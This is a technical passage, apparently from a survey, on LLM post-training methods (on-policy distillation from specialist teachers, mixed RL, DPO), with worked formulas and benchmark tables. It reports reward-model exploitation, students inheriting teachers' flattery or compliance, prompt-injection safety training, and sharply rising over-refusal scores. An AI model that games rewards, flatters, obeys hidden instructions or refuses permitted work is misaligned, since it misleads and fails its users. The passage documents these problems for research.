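In the earlier example, suppose the student has learned from letters to end a mathematics solution after a few lines. It assigns the end-of-answer token a probability of 0.60, but the reasoning teacher assigns it only 0.03. The advantage is log(0.03/0.60), or about −3.0, so training makes the early ending less likely. Suppose the student instead samples a word that begins a check of its work. If the student assigns that word a probability of 0.10 and the teacher assigns it 0.50, the advantage is log(0.50/0.10), or about +1.6.

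The general RL checkpoint is the teacher for letters, so training on them doesn't push the student to make them longer. If the student starts from that checkpoint, the two models are initially identical, so the advantages on letters start near zero. They grow if relearning mathematics changes how the student writes letters. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls such a teacher "a memory of a previous training stage".

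This final stage therefore also mixes requests from several earlier stages, but it uses teachers in place of rewards. Because the advantage comes from the teacher rather than from comparing responses, each request needs only one response, compared with groups of 32 in reasoning RL. Zhipu uses batches of 1,024 for this stage.

*GLM-5* is inconsistent about when distillation happens. Its introduction describes distillation throughout the RL sequence, but its methods section describes it as the final stage. The methods section also mentions recovering skills from SFT, reasoning RL and general RL, but not from agentic RL.

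The GLM-5 paper gives no scores from before and after distillation, so the effect of this step can't be isolated. The finished model scored 92.7 on the first AIME paper of 2026, almost the same as GLM-4.7's 92.9, and 86.0 on GPQA Diamond, up from 85.7. It also improved on GLM-4.7 in Zhipu's tests of instruction following and multilingual dialogue, and ranked first among open models in LMArena's text ranking. But GLM-5 also has a different and larger base model, new data and more agentic training, so the comparison with GLM-4.7 doesn't show what distillation contributed. Nor do the final scores show whether reasoning declined during general RL and then recovered, or never declined.

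### Evidence that distillation can restore a skill

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* reports a smaller experiment that did measure loss and recovery. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher to restore its chat behavior. In the version below, chat data made up 30% of the training mixture.

| Model | Questions about company documents | IFEval |
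|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents and chat | 36% | 79% |
| After distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered four of the six points lost on IFEval without losing the new knowledge. This gain is larger than noise if the test was about as noisy as it was on Olmo 3. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) compares this directly to GLM-5's problem. The comparison is fair, though the loss in this case came from learning documents rather than from general RL.

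Nemotron-Cascade 2 is a closer comparison to GLM-5, since distillation restored about two points on AIME 2025 that the model had apparently lost during earlier RL. Yang and colleagues found that carefully ordering the stages reduced forgetting, but scores still fluctuated as they added more kinds of training. For each kind of benchmark, they used the strongest checkpoint as the teacher. Zhipu uses the final checkpoint of each stage, which is simpler, but that checkpoint may not be the best one.

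Distillation trains on the student's own answers, so it works best when the student still sometimes produces the lost behavior. Thinking Machines notes that SFT is better for adding behavior the student almost never produces. The student also picks up the teacher's faults, including any tricks the teacher learned to get high scores from a reward model.

*Denser ≠ Better* found that on-policy self-distillation, in which a model serves as its own teacher, sped up learning on a new task but did not prevent forgetting. This is consistent with the recovery in Qwen3-8B, whose teacher was a copy from before the damage. The finding suggests that training on the student's own answers isn't enough to prevent forgetting, and that it matters which skills the teacher still has.

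### DeepSeek-V3.2's single mixed stage

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) starts with specialist models for mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agentic tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. DeepSeek trained each from the same base model with large-scale RL, then used them to write SFT data for a single model. DeepSeek also included writing and general questions. It reports that SFT brought the single model close to the specialists' performance and that further RL closed the remaining gap, but it doesn't give the specialists' scores.

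That further RL is a single GRPO stage covering reasoning, agentic tasks and human alignment. DeepSeek combined them to balance performance across domains and avoid the forgetting common in multi-stage training. The stage includes both reasoning problems and general requests throughout, whereas R1's final stage added general requests only near the end.

For reasoning and agentic tasks, DeepSeek checks results with rules, penalizes excessive length, and keeps the language-consistency reward from R1. For general tasks, a generative reward model scores each response against a rubric specific to that request. A rubric for a condolence letter might reward mentioning the person who died and avoiding advice, while one for a product comparison might reward a clear recommendation. DeepSeek doesn't list a separate length penalty for general tasks, though a rubric could reward a short answer.

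V3.2's version of GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so a trivial difference in reward between two good letters has little effect on training, unlike in R1's final stage. However, the scale of each reward now matters. If rubric scores for letters all fall between 0.7 and 0.8 while mathematics scores are 0 or 1, mathematics will influence training much more unless DeepSeek adjusts the reward scales or the mix of tasks.

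### Keeping the mixed run stable

V3.2's RL ran for thousands of steps, and DeepSeek spent more than 10% as much on post-training as on pretraining. It made four changes to keep GRPO stable at this scale:

- **A corrected KL penalty.** The usual estimate can overreact when the model makes a token much less likely than the reference copy does. If the probabilities are 0.005 and 0.5, the old formula pushes the token back up with a weight of 99. On freshly sampled text, the corrected formula uses a weight of about 4.6. DeepSeek also varies the strength of the penalty by domain, and found that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none.
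- **Ignoring outdated failures.** DeepSeek generates a large batch of answers and uses it for several updates, during which the model changes. It leaves out answers with a negative advantage if the current model has moved too far from the one that wrote them.
- **Consistent routing.** V3.2 uses only some of its subnetworks, called experts, for each token. The software for writing answers and the software for training can choose different experts for the same text, so DeepSeek makes training reuse the original choice.
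- **Consistent sampling limits.** When the model writes an answer, DeepSeek excludes very unlikely tokens. Applying the same exclusions during training helped the model keep to one language.

These changes mainly prevent erratic updates. The KL penalty may also reduce forgetting, but DeepSeek doesn't test that. GLM-5's reasoning RL omitted the penalty to speed up improvement, which may have increased the model's need to recover lost skills later.

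### What DeepSeek measured

*DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* (2025), the report on an experimental version from September 2025, contains training curves for the mixed stage. Scores on web search and software engineering rose steadily over about 1,400 steps. The report has no matching curves for mathematics or general requests, so it doesn't show whether or how those skills changed.

The experimental model scored slightly lower than its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, on three reasoning tests. On HMMT, a mathematics competition, it scored 83.6, compared with 86.1 for Terminus. DeepSeek attributes the gap to shorter reasoning, and found that it disappeared at intermediate checkpoints that used about as many tokens as Terminus. Both models had the same post-training, so we can't tell from their scores whether merging the RL stages helped.

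The comparison with DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale is more revealing. DeepSeek trained that model only on reasoning data and used a weaker length penalty. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of difficult expert questions.

| Benchmark | V3.2 | Speciale | V3.2 tokens | Speciale tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.1 | 96.0 | 16,000 | 23,000 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 92.5 | 99.2 | 19,000 | 27,000 |
| LiveCodeBench | 83.3 | 88.7 | 16,000 | 27,000 |
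| GPQA Diamond | 82.4 | 85.7 | 7,000 | 16,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.1 | 30.6 | 21,000 | 35,000 |

V3.2 scores about 3 to 7 points lower than Speciale, but this gap doesn't measure forgetting, because V3.2 did not descend from Speciale. Speciale also had extra data and rewards for mathematical proofs. Length probably accounts for much of the gap, since Speciale used 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tokens and DeepSeek reports that removing the length restriction improved V3.2 itself. The table therefore gives a rough idea of how far a more general model that uses fewer tokens falls behind in reasoning, but it doesn't separate the effect of general training from the effect of shorter outputs.

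DeepSeek doesn't compare the mixed stage with the same training in sequence. As with GLM-5, the remedy is plausible but its effect is unknown.

A model can also forget skills during a mixed stage. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that a model can lose skills during a single RL run even when the run draws problems at random from a fixed dataset. As the model changes, so does the set of problems it can learn from. A problem it always solves no longer affects training, so other updates can weaken that skill until the model starts to fail again. DeepSeek's claim to have avoided forgetting between stages may be right, but it doesn't cover forgetting within a stage.

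### When to use each design

A single mixed stage works better when the developer has all the tasks and rewards ready at the start and the tasks take similar amounts of time. It is especially useful when rewards conflict, such as when proofs should be long and letters short, because the model can learn which behavior suits which request. However, the developer has to find a good balance of tasks, and adding a skill later may mean repeating the run or risking the forgetting that mixing was meant to prevent. A long mixed run can also lead to the trade-offs between skills that Interconnects describes.

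Training in separate stages and then distilling suits tasks that need very different training systems. GLM-5's agents can take so long to finish a job that other processors would sit idle, so Zhipu built a separate system that generates answers and trains the model independently. Training in stages also lets a developer add a new skill to an existing model and then restore the skills this weakened. To do this, the developer must save good checkpoints, run them as teachers and have suitable prompts for every skill worth protecting, because a skill with no teacher or prompts in the final mix may not recover.

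For a small team with a working reasoning model, the sequence is probably more practical. The team can test the model after general training, check whether any lost reasoning skill returns when the model is allowed longer answers, and distil only if it doesn't. A large developer building a model from scratch has more to gain from mixing, since it can plan all the tasks together.

DeepSeek has since moved away from its own mixed stage. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps the specialists but replaces mixed RL entirely with on-policy distillation.

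## MiMo, DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra: merging specialist models by distillation

Xiaomi (MiMo-V2-Flash, January 2026), DeepSeek (DeepSeek-V4, April 2026) and NVIDIA (Nemotron 3 Ultra, June 2026) each trained separate specialist models and merged them through on-policy distillation. Xiaomi calls the method multi-teacher on-policy distillation. It resembles the last step of GLM-5's training, but Zhipu used that step to recover skills the model had lost, while these developers use it to combine the specialists' skills in one model.

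Merging specialists by distillation could remove much of the conflict between helpfulness and reasoning. R1 got worse at programming when DeepSeek trained it on preferences for too long. A chat specialist can get worse at programming too without harming the final model, because the final model learns only chat from it and learns programming from another specialist. A developer could then train harder on preferences than DeepSeek did with R1, and wouldn't need a final stage to repair the damage.

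### From specialists to one student

1. The developer fine-tunes a base model on a broad mix of examples.
2. Copies of that checkpoint go through RL separately, one for each domain, with whatever rewards and settings suit the domain. The developer then freezes them as teachers.
3. The student starts from the same checkpoint and writes its own response to each request.
4. The software sends the response to the teacher for that request's domain. The teacher writes nothing and only rates the student's tokens.
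5. Training moves the student's token probabilities towards that teacher's, as in GLM-5's last stage.

The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model with twelve teachers, notes that adding teachers doesn't increase the compute needed for scoring, because each response goes to only one teacher.

### The loss, worked for one token

At each position in its response, the student minimizes the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the teacher:

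loss = Σ S(v) × log(S(v) / T(v))

The sum runs over every possible next token v. S(v) is the student's probability for that token and T(v) is the teacher's. The loss is zero only when the two probabilities are equal for every token.

Suppose a user asks whether a sentence needs a comma, and the student is about to write the first word of its answer. To keep the sum short, suppose only three words are possible.

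| Word | Student | Chat teacher | log(teacher / student) | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 | +1.15 |
| Yes | 0.40 | 0.80 | +0.69 | −0.28 |
| It | 0.10 | 0.15 | +0.41 | −0.04 |

The loss is 0.83, and nearly all of it comes from the student's tendency to open with a compliment. Xiaomi and NVIDIA use only the word the student generated, rather than computing the whole sum, and treat that word's value in the fourth column as its advantage, as Zhipu does. Averaged over many responses, these updates push the model in the same direction as the full sum would.

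By default, Xiaomi adds a second term:

advantage = log(teacher / student) + α × outcome advantage

The outcome advantage comes from an ordinary reward, such as whether the final answer is correct, and α sets its weight. This term can reward a student for a correct solution that its teacher would have been unlikely to write, so the teacher's ability doesn't strictly limit the student's.

Because the loss weights each word by the student's own probability, a word the student almost never writes contributes almost nothing, no matter how likely it is under the teacher. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* calls this behavior "mode-seeking" and considers it ideal for transferring skills, since it concentrates the student on the teacher's most confident choices. This makes sense for proofs, but it may be less desirable for writing such as a wedding toast, where the student should learn some of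 the teacher's range. *Micius-Flash* (2026), which describes a smaller model with four teachers, instead uses a forward KL loss, which weights words by the teacher's probability. It counts the teacher's 32 most likely tokens individually, so a good opening still affects the loss even if the student rarely writes it.

### MiMo-V2-Flash

MiMo-V2-Flash has 309 billion parameters and uses 15 billion for each token. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Xiaomi trained specialist models for search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety. For helpfulness and safety, a judge model scored responses against detailed rubrics and reference answers.

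The table shows scores for the student before and after distillation, and for the best available teacher. The IFBench scores come from *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later Xiaomi paper on the method, and the other scores come from the technical report. BrowseComp tests web research.

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
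| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| IFBench | 55.4 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| BrowseComp | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.9 | 84.9 (the student itself) | 84.3 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 (the student itself) | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (the student itself) | 86.2 |

The student matched its specialists in mathematics and code. On IFBench it closed 84% of the gap, a large gain in instruction following without a separate final stage for it. Web research skills transferred much less well.

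The Arena-Hard rows are the most relevant to helpfulness, but they don't show that the student learned it from a specialist. Xiaomi lists the student as the best teacher for these tests, so none of the specialists beat the undistilled student on them. MiMo-V2-Flash had apparently learned most of its conversational ability during SFT, from millions of examples written by Xiaomi's earlier specialists. Distillation then raised one of the two scores by about four points and lowered the other by about the same amount. A frozen copy of the student provides no training signal at first because the two models are identical, so these changes probably began with the other teachers or the outcome rewards. Xiaomi's comparison includes no safety test, although one of the specialists was trained for safety.

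*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, which also handles images, ends its training with distillation and again includes a frozen copy of the student among the teachers. The copy limits how far the student drifts on requests where the other teachers would pull it toward unfamiliar outputs.

### Distillation against other ways of combining skills

Ma and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison, which the reports on large models lack. They fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, then tried several ways of combining mathematics, instruction following and software engineering, all starting from that checkpoint. The last column shows how much of the gap between student and specialists each method closed on average.

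| Method | AIME 2025 and 2026 | IFBench | IFEval | SWE-bench Verified | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before | 50.0 | 42.7 | 84.2 | 35.8 | 0% |
| Specialists | 59.2 | 78.4 | 95.5 | 51.2 | 100% |
| Distillation | 58.4 | 77.9 | 93.8 | 50.4 | 94% |
| One mixed RL run | 58.2 | 75.0 | 94.6 | 48.8 | 88% |
| SFT on specialists' responses | 57.5 | 81.0 | 93.4 | 45.8 | 82% |
| RL in sequence | 55.2 | 77.1 | 95.8 | 47.8 | 78% |

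Distillation ranks first, but its lead over mixed RL is small. Almost two thirds of that lead comes from SWE-bench Verified, where the difference is eight of 500 tasks and the researchers tested each model only once. Repeating the test could easily shrink the lead.

Instruction following alone gives little reason to choose distillation. The sequential run trained instruction following first and still kept 98% of the specialist's gain after RL on mathematics and then on software. IFEval scores also held up well under later reasoning RL in the first Nemotron-Cascade. The loss was larger in mathematics, where the sequential run ended with only 57% of the specialist's gain.

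The student reached its plateau after about 25,000 instruction-following samples, whereas mixed RL needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain. But the instruction-following specialist had already trained on about 175,000, so the method doesn't save much computation overall. Its practical advantages are that teams can work in parallel and that when one run fails, only that specialist has to start again.

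In another test, Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a larger and stronger model. The student's AIME 2026 score fell from 54.5 before distillation to 51.6, whereas it had reached 65.3 with the original specialist. At the start, the divergence between student and teacher was about five times as large as with the original specialist. The stronger teacher assigned low probability to many of the student's tokens, so training mostly lowered the probability of what the student wrote and offered few good alternatives to reinforce.

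Qwen had nevertheless successfully distilled the same large model into smaller ones. It first trained the smaller models to reproduce the large model's responses, which probably made them similar enough to it for on-policy distillation to work. A developer who wants to copy the style of someone else's popular chat model would likely need a similar first step.

None of these experiments included open-ended requests or safety, so they don't show whether distillation preserves helpfulness better than mixed RL does.

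### DeepSeek-V4 and the whole vocabulary

According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, DeepSeek computes the loss for DeepSeek-V4 by summing over the entire vocabulary at each position, to estimate the divergence between student and teacher more faithfully.

In the comma example, the student writes "It" only one time in ten, so a method that uses only sampled words captures the teacher's slight preference for "It" only one time in ten. The full sum uses all three probabilities every time. But a real vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so the full sum takes a lot of computation for a large model with many teachers.

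Other developers haven't found that the extra information helps. When Ma and colleagues used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens instead of the sampled one, the share of the gap closed fell from 94% to 91%, and the IFBench score fell by two points. NVIDIA tried both the most likely tokens and the full vocabulary for Nemotron 3 Ultra, saw no improvement, and got consistently worse results on some agentic tests. It suspects that a teacher's probabilities become unreliable when the student generates text that the teacher never would, and that matching all of them adds noise. DeepSeek's teachers may be closer to its student, so the full comparison could work better there.

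### Nemotron 3 Ultra: separate teachers for chat, instructions and safety

Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion for each token. NVIDIA first trained it with SFT and a joint RL stage that already included chat, safety and instruction following. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) explains that each new kind of task left fewer examples of the others in a training batch, which limited what the model could learn about each. NVIDIA therefore trained more than ten specialists and distilled them into the joint RL checkpoint. It then trained some new specialists from the result and distilled again.

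Three of the specialists cover most of what other developers put in a general or preference stage.

**The chat teacher** went through several rounds of RLHF. After each round, NVIDIA tested it on internal chat benchmarks to find weaknesses, then collected data to address them. NVIDIA had noticed that larger models increasingly exploited flaws in the reward model, especially when the reward model was smaller or less capable, so it built a new generative reward model from Ultra. The new reward model can judge responses by written principles, which let NVIDIA change what was rewarded between rounds without retraining the reward model.

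**The instruction-following and factuality teacher** continued training from the joint RL checkpoint. NVIDIA trained it on strict formats, instructions that change partway through a conversation, and long conversations that must stay coherent. NVIDIA also trained it to abstain when it lacked an answer, and adjusted the reward for abstaining during training because a model that abstains too readily stops answering questions it could get right. The mix included RLHF data to keep responses helpful and natural.

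**The agentic safety teacher** learned to resist instructions hidden in documents. In each task, a user makes a harmless request that requires the model to read something, such as a résumé or a support ticket, and the text contains an instruction to misuse another tool. Nemotron 3 Super rewrote these instructions until Nemotron 3 Nano followed one, and NVIDIA kept only the successful attacks. A program checked whether the model in training made the forbidden tool call. This training covered only hidden instructions, while the earlier joint RL covered refusing a user's own harmful requests.

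NVIDIA published scores for each step. Multi-Challenge tests multi-turn conversation. The non-hallucination rate is how often the model abstains instead of guessing when it can't answer a question correctly.

| Benchmark | SFT | Joint RL | First distillation | Second distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 62.3 | 78.4 | 80.0 | 81.7 | 83.0 |
| Multi-Challenge | 53.3 | 60.3 | 62.8 | 63.8 | 63.3 |
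| Non-hallucination rate | 4.8 | 46.3 | 77.9 | 78.7 | 87.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 63.5 | 65.8 | 70.1 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 85.5 | 87.4 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 19.7 | 25.6 | 25.9 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

IFBench gained 19 points after SFT, 16 of them from joint RL. Distillation added only about three, though this was most of the gain available from the specialist. Abstention improved more, by 32 points over the two rounds. These gains did not reduce reasoning performance, as scores on both reasoning tests in the table also ended higher than they were after joint RL.

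NVIDIA says the transfer is uneven because a teacher can't reinforce what the student doesn't write, a limit that Thinking Machines had also noted. Any model can write "I don't know", so the teacher only has to make that answer more likely in the right places. But a hard question from Humanity's Last Exam may require a line of reasoning that the student almost never attempts. The student can already vary its tone, length and willingness to abstain, which is a good reason to expect helpfulness to transfer well.

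Teachers that had gone through their own SFT caused a related problem, which NVIDIA addressed by briefly fine-tuning the student on each teacher's kind of data before distillation. The student scored 46.7 on GDPval, a test of office work, with this warm-up and 35.3 without it. The warm-up made almost no difference on Humanity's Last Exam.

NVIDIA documents the transfer of instruction following and abstention well. But the table has no row for chat preference or resistance to hidden instructions, so readers can't tell how much of the chat and safety teachers' behavior reached the student.

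### Nemotron 3.5 Super: a second stage for chat

Nemotron 3.5 Super, from October 2026, has 120 billion parameters and also handles images and video. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes SFT, then 120 steps of joint RL that included RLHF. The resulting checkpoint became the student, and most teachers were copies of it trained further with RL.

NVIDIA trained the alignment teacher mainly with RLHF. It compared each response with a fixed response from Google's Gemma 4 31B, whereas Nemotron 3 Nano's responses had been compared with one another. The reward was the average of separate scores on several rubrics. NVIDIA also added new preference data, examples that discourage language mixing, abstention training, and a small penalty for long reasoning.

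NVIDIA found that benchmark scores improved at different speeds during distillation, and some peaked within a few steps and then declined. It therefore split distillation into two stages, starting with the domains that improve quickly and then tend to decline. The second stage covered the slower domains, including chat.

| Source of training signal | Share of requests, stage 1 | Share of requests, stage 2 |
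|---|---|---|
| Agentic teacher | 35% | none |
| Reasoning teacher | 25% | none |
| Alignment teacher | 20% | 30% |
| Vision tool-use teacher | 15% | 20% |
| Vision-reasoning teacher | none | 20% |
| Video teacher | none | 20% |
| Self-anchor | 5% | 10% |

The self-anchor is a frozen copy of the student from the start of each stage. In stage 2, it serves as the teacher for agentic and reasoning requests. These requests have no effect while the student handles them as it did after stage 1, but they pull it back if it starts to drift. In its October 2025 experiment, Thinking Machines used an earlier checkpoint to restore instruction following after later training had weakened it. NVIDIA uses one during the new training, which should prevent some of this damage.

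Stage 1 lasted 30 steps of 512 requests each, and stage 2 lasted 40 steps of 1,024 each. The alignment teacher therefore scored only about 15,000 responses in total.

In stage 2, NVIDIA also softened the teachers by replacing each teacher's probability with a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student. In the comma example, the target for "Great" becomes 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.41, and the advantage shrinks from −2.30 to log(0.41/0.50), or −0.20. For "Yes" it shrinks from +0.69 to +0.18. No token can have an advantage below log(0.8), about −0.22, so a single token to which the teacher assigns almost no probability can't dominate an update.

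NVIDIA doesn't report chat scores from before and after either stage, so we can't tell how much the second stage improved chat, its main target. It does compare response length and the share of attempts that hit a length limit before and after the whole distillation process.

| Benchmark | Tokens before | Tokens after | Cut off before | Cut off after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision (basic visual reasoning) | 42,300 | 11,200 | 39.0% | 1.9% |
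| Tau3 Banking (customer service) | 35,200 | 13,700 | 20.9% | 0.3% |
| AA-Omniscience (factual questions) | 10,000 | 5,600 | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 4,700 | 4,700 | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Before distillation, the model failed to stop thinking in 153 of 776 banking conversations, repeatedly reopening conclusions it had already reached. Afterwards, it did so in only one. Several teachers could have caused this change, since both the alignment and video teachers had learned to prefer shorter reasoning. Abstention changed little, with a non-hallucination rate of about 68% before distillation and 70% in the finished model, perhaps because joint RL had already produced most of the improvement.

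The finished model's chat results depend on who judges. In NVIDIA's internal chat benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro compares a model's responses with others taken from human preference votes. Super wins 52.7% of these comparisons and Ultra 34.3%, though Ultra is more than four times as large. On the Text Arena, where humans vote, the two are nearly level after adjustment for style, with preliminary ratings of 1420 ± 12 for Super and 1426 ± 7 for Ultra. Ultra leads by 32 points without the adjustment, but Super leads by 55 in a ranking that also considers factual accuracy. The alignment teacher may have improved the model in ways that affect the judge's choices and factual accuracy more than the average voter's choices. NVIDIA also used an internal chat benchmark to track the teacher's progress, which makes a high score on that kind of test less informative.

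The instruction-following results suggest the opposite. Ultra, which had a dedicated teacher for this skill, scores 82.9 on IFBench, while Super, which had none, scores 70.9 under the same grading. The difference in size could also explain the gap, but this is less convincing because Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, with 30 billion parameters, scores 72.0 under slightly more lenient grading. Lightning was trained only with SFT and RL with verifiable rewards, without distillation.

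Super's pipeline also qualifies the idea that no repair stage is needed after merging. Training one skill could still weaken another because they share the same weights, so NVIDIA had to decide which skills to train last. It put chat in the last stage that changes how the model answers.

### What a student inherits

The loss doesn't show when a student is copying its teacher's faults. If the chat teacher had learned to open with "Great" 80% of the time because its reward model scored such openings highly, the student in the comma example would learn to flatter more, and its loss would fall steadily. Adding an outcome reward, as Xiaomi does, could correct the teacher's mistakes in mathematics. For chat, that reward would have to come from another judge model, which might share the first reward model's weakness.

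Training specialists separately may make reward hacking harder to notice. When R1's preference run went on too long, DeepSeek could tell from the falling Codeforces score that something was wrong. A team training a chat specialist has less reason to track its programming score, since that specialist will never be used to teach programming. The team therefore needs other checks, such as regular human ratings of the specialist's answers.

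Some trade-offs also can't be divided among teachers, because they arise within a single request. For example, if a user asks for a condolence letter of exactly 100 words, the instruction-following teacher would favor 100 words, while the chat teacher might favor a warmer letter of 120. The software sends the response to only one of them, so the domain the developer chose for that request determines which quality the student learns. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* identifies how to resolve such conflicts and how much weight to give each teacher as decisions that developers must make for every system of this kind.

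The same applies to safety. If a user hides a harmful request in a programming task, the coding teacher will probably score the response. If that teacher became more compliant during its own RL, the student will learn that compliance along with the coding skills, even if a safety specialist in the mix would have refused. To find out, developers would need to test every teacher, not only the safety specialist, on harmful requests and on harmless ones that resemble them, then run the same tests on the student before and after distillation.

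## Apertus 1.5, Solar Open and Rufus-Air: what each added stage changed

Three projects from 2026 kept the older arrangement of starting each stage from the previous stage's checkpoint, rather than merging specialists trained in parallel. Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus 1.5, the South Korean company Upstage built Solar Open, and a team at Amazon built Rufus-Air as a recipe that groups outside the frontier laboratories could repeat. All three did preference training after RL, but each used a different method.

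### Apertus 1.5 and its RL stage

Apertus 1.5 comes in two sizes, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and can answer with or without a reasoning trace. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) gives scores after every stage: SFT, RL with verifiable rewards, direct preference optimization (DPO) and, at 8B only, a last stage based on a written charter. The team also released the intermediate checkpoints, so others can run additional tests.

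The RL stage only partly counts as reasoning RL. Its rewards come from answer checks, constraint checkers and test cases, but mathematics and code make up only about 39% of its 349,300 prompts. Instruction following makes up another 23%, and the rest includes translated puzzles, images and tables. The model also answered some prompts with thinking switched off.

The effect on reasoning was modest. With thinking on, the average over 15 benchmarks rose from 50.0 to 50.8 at 8B and from 53.7 to 54.7 at 70B. The finished 8B model scores 22.9 on AIME 2024 with thinking on, compared with 74.2 for the thinking version of Olmo 3 7B. The later stages therefore had much less reasoning skill to damage than the later stages of R1 or Qwen3 did.

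### How DPO works

DPO replaces the separate reward model with a loss computed directly on each pair of responses, one better and one worse:

loss = −log sigmoid(β × [log(new(better) / old(better)) − log(new(worse) / old(worse))])

Here "new" is the probability of the whole response under the model being trained, and "old" is its probability under a frozen copy of that model from the start of the stage. The formula is the pairwise one DeepSeek used for R1's reward model, except that β times the log ratio replaces the reward model's score.

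At the start the two copies are identical, so both logs are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises the log for the better response to +5 and lowers the log for the worse one to −5. The difference is 10, multiplying by β gives 1, and the loss falls to 0.31. On a 250-token response, a log of +5 means only about 2% more probability per token. With a larger β, a smaller change lowers the loss by the same amount, so the model stays closer to the frozen copy.

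Offline DPO uses a fixed set of response pairs. For Apertus, 24 models of very different sizes answered each prompt, a Qwen3 model scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed the pair. In online DPO, the model being trained writes the responses. Apertus 8B wrote 12 per prompt and Apertus 70B wrote eight, and a smaller Qwen model scored them only on helpfulness.

Xu and colleagues compared offline and online DPO from the same 8B SFT checkpoint. Offline DPO barely changed the IFEval score, which went from 80.2 to 80.0. Online DPO raised it to 86.1 without using programs to check the constraints, slightly above the 85.8 reached by RL with such programs. Running online DPO after RL gave the best result, 89.6.

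The 8B model therefore had only online DPO. At 70B, online DPO on its own produced short, brittle answers, so the team ran offline DPO first.

### What DPO changed

The first table tracks the 8B model. Scores are with thinking off unless marked otherwise. MATH is a large set of competition problems, and BBH contains varied reasoning puzzles.

| Benchmark (8B) | SFT | RL | DPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
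| IFEval | 80.2 | 85.8 | 89.6 | 90.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 20.0 | 20.6 | 32.7 | 42.7 |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 18.9 | 19.7 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Charter alignment | 33.4 | 34.3 | 56.8 | 66.7 |
| MATH | 35.2 | 39.7 | 44.6 | 41.4 |
| MATH, thinking on | 51.6 | 55.8 | 59.3 | 60.3 |
| BBH | 67.9 | 69.1 | 71.1 | 68.2 |
| Over-refusal | 3.6 | 7.6 | 79.0 | 81.5 |

The second follows the 70B model, whose released version stops at DPO.

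| Benchmark (70B) | SFT | RL | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 83.5 | 90.8 | 89.8 |
| AlpacaEval | 22.6 | 25.9 | 59.4 |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 23.5 | 27.4 | 66.2 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| Charter alignment | 41.7 | 50.9 | 72.2 |
| MATH | 38.0 | 45.8 | 52.8 |
| MATH, thinking on | 56.6 | 55.2 | 59.7 |
| BBH | 72.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 |
| Over-refusal | 2.9 | 24.7 | 67.6 |

RL produced most of the improvement in instruction following and hardly changed the preference scores at 8B. DPO then added 12.1 points on AlpacaEval and 13.9 on Arena-Hard v0.1 at 8B, and 33.5 and 38.8 points at 70B.

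Answer length explains little of this. The 8B model's answers became slightly shorter during DPO. The 70B model's answers grew from 253 to 495 tokens on average, but its AlpacaEval score, which is corrected for length, still rose by 33.5 points. The 70B model had scored only 22.6 after SFT, when its answers averaged 367 tokens, so short answers weren't what had kept its score low.

The size of the gain depends on the test. On Arena-Hard v2, which uses harder requests and a different judge, the 8B model gained nothing and the 70B model gained 5.5 points. DPO seems to have improved answers to ordinary requests much more than answers to difficult ones.

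DPO also raised MATH scores by 4.9 points at 8B and 7.0 at 70B with thinking off. At 70B, the share of repetitive, collapsed outputs fell from 10.6% to 3.3%. The average over the whole development suite rose by 5.5 points at 8B and 5.9 at 70B, but the gains were 2.4 and 0.7 on six benchmarks that the team never consulted when choosing checkpoints. None of those six benchmarks measures chat, so the results don't contradict the preference gains, but they suggest that the broader improvement is smaller than the development-suite average.

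Preference training also lowered some scores. The 70B model lost 8.5 points on BBH, and about 10 with thinking on. The models lost about 17 points on the RefCOCO tests, which measure how well they locate objects in images. They still found the right object but drew looser boxes around it. The DPO data contained no images, so nothing in the stage rewarded precise boxes.

### The rise in over-refusal

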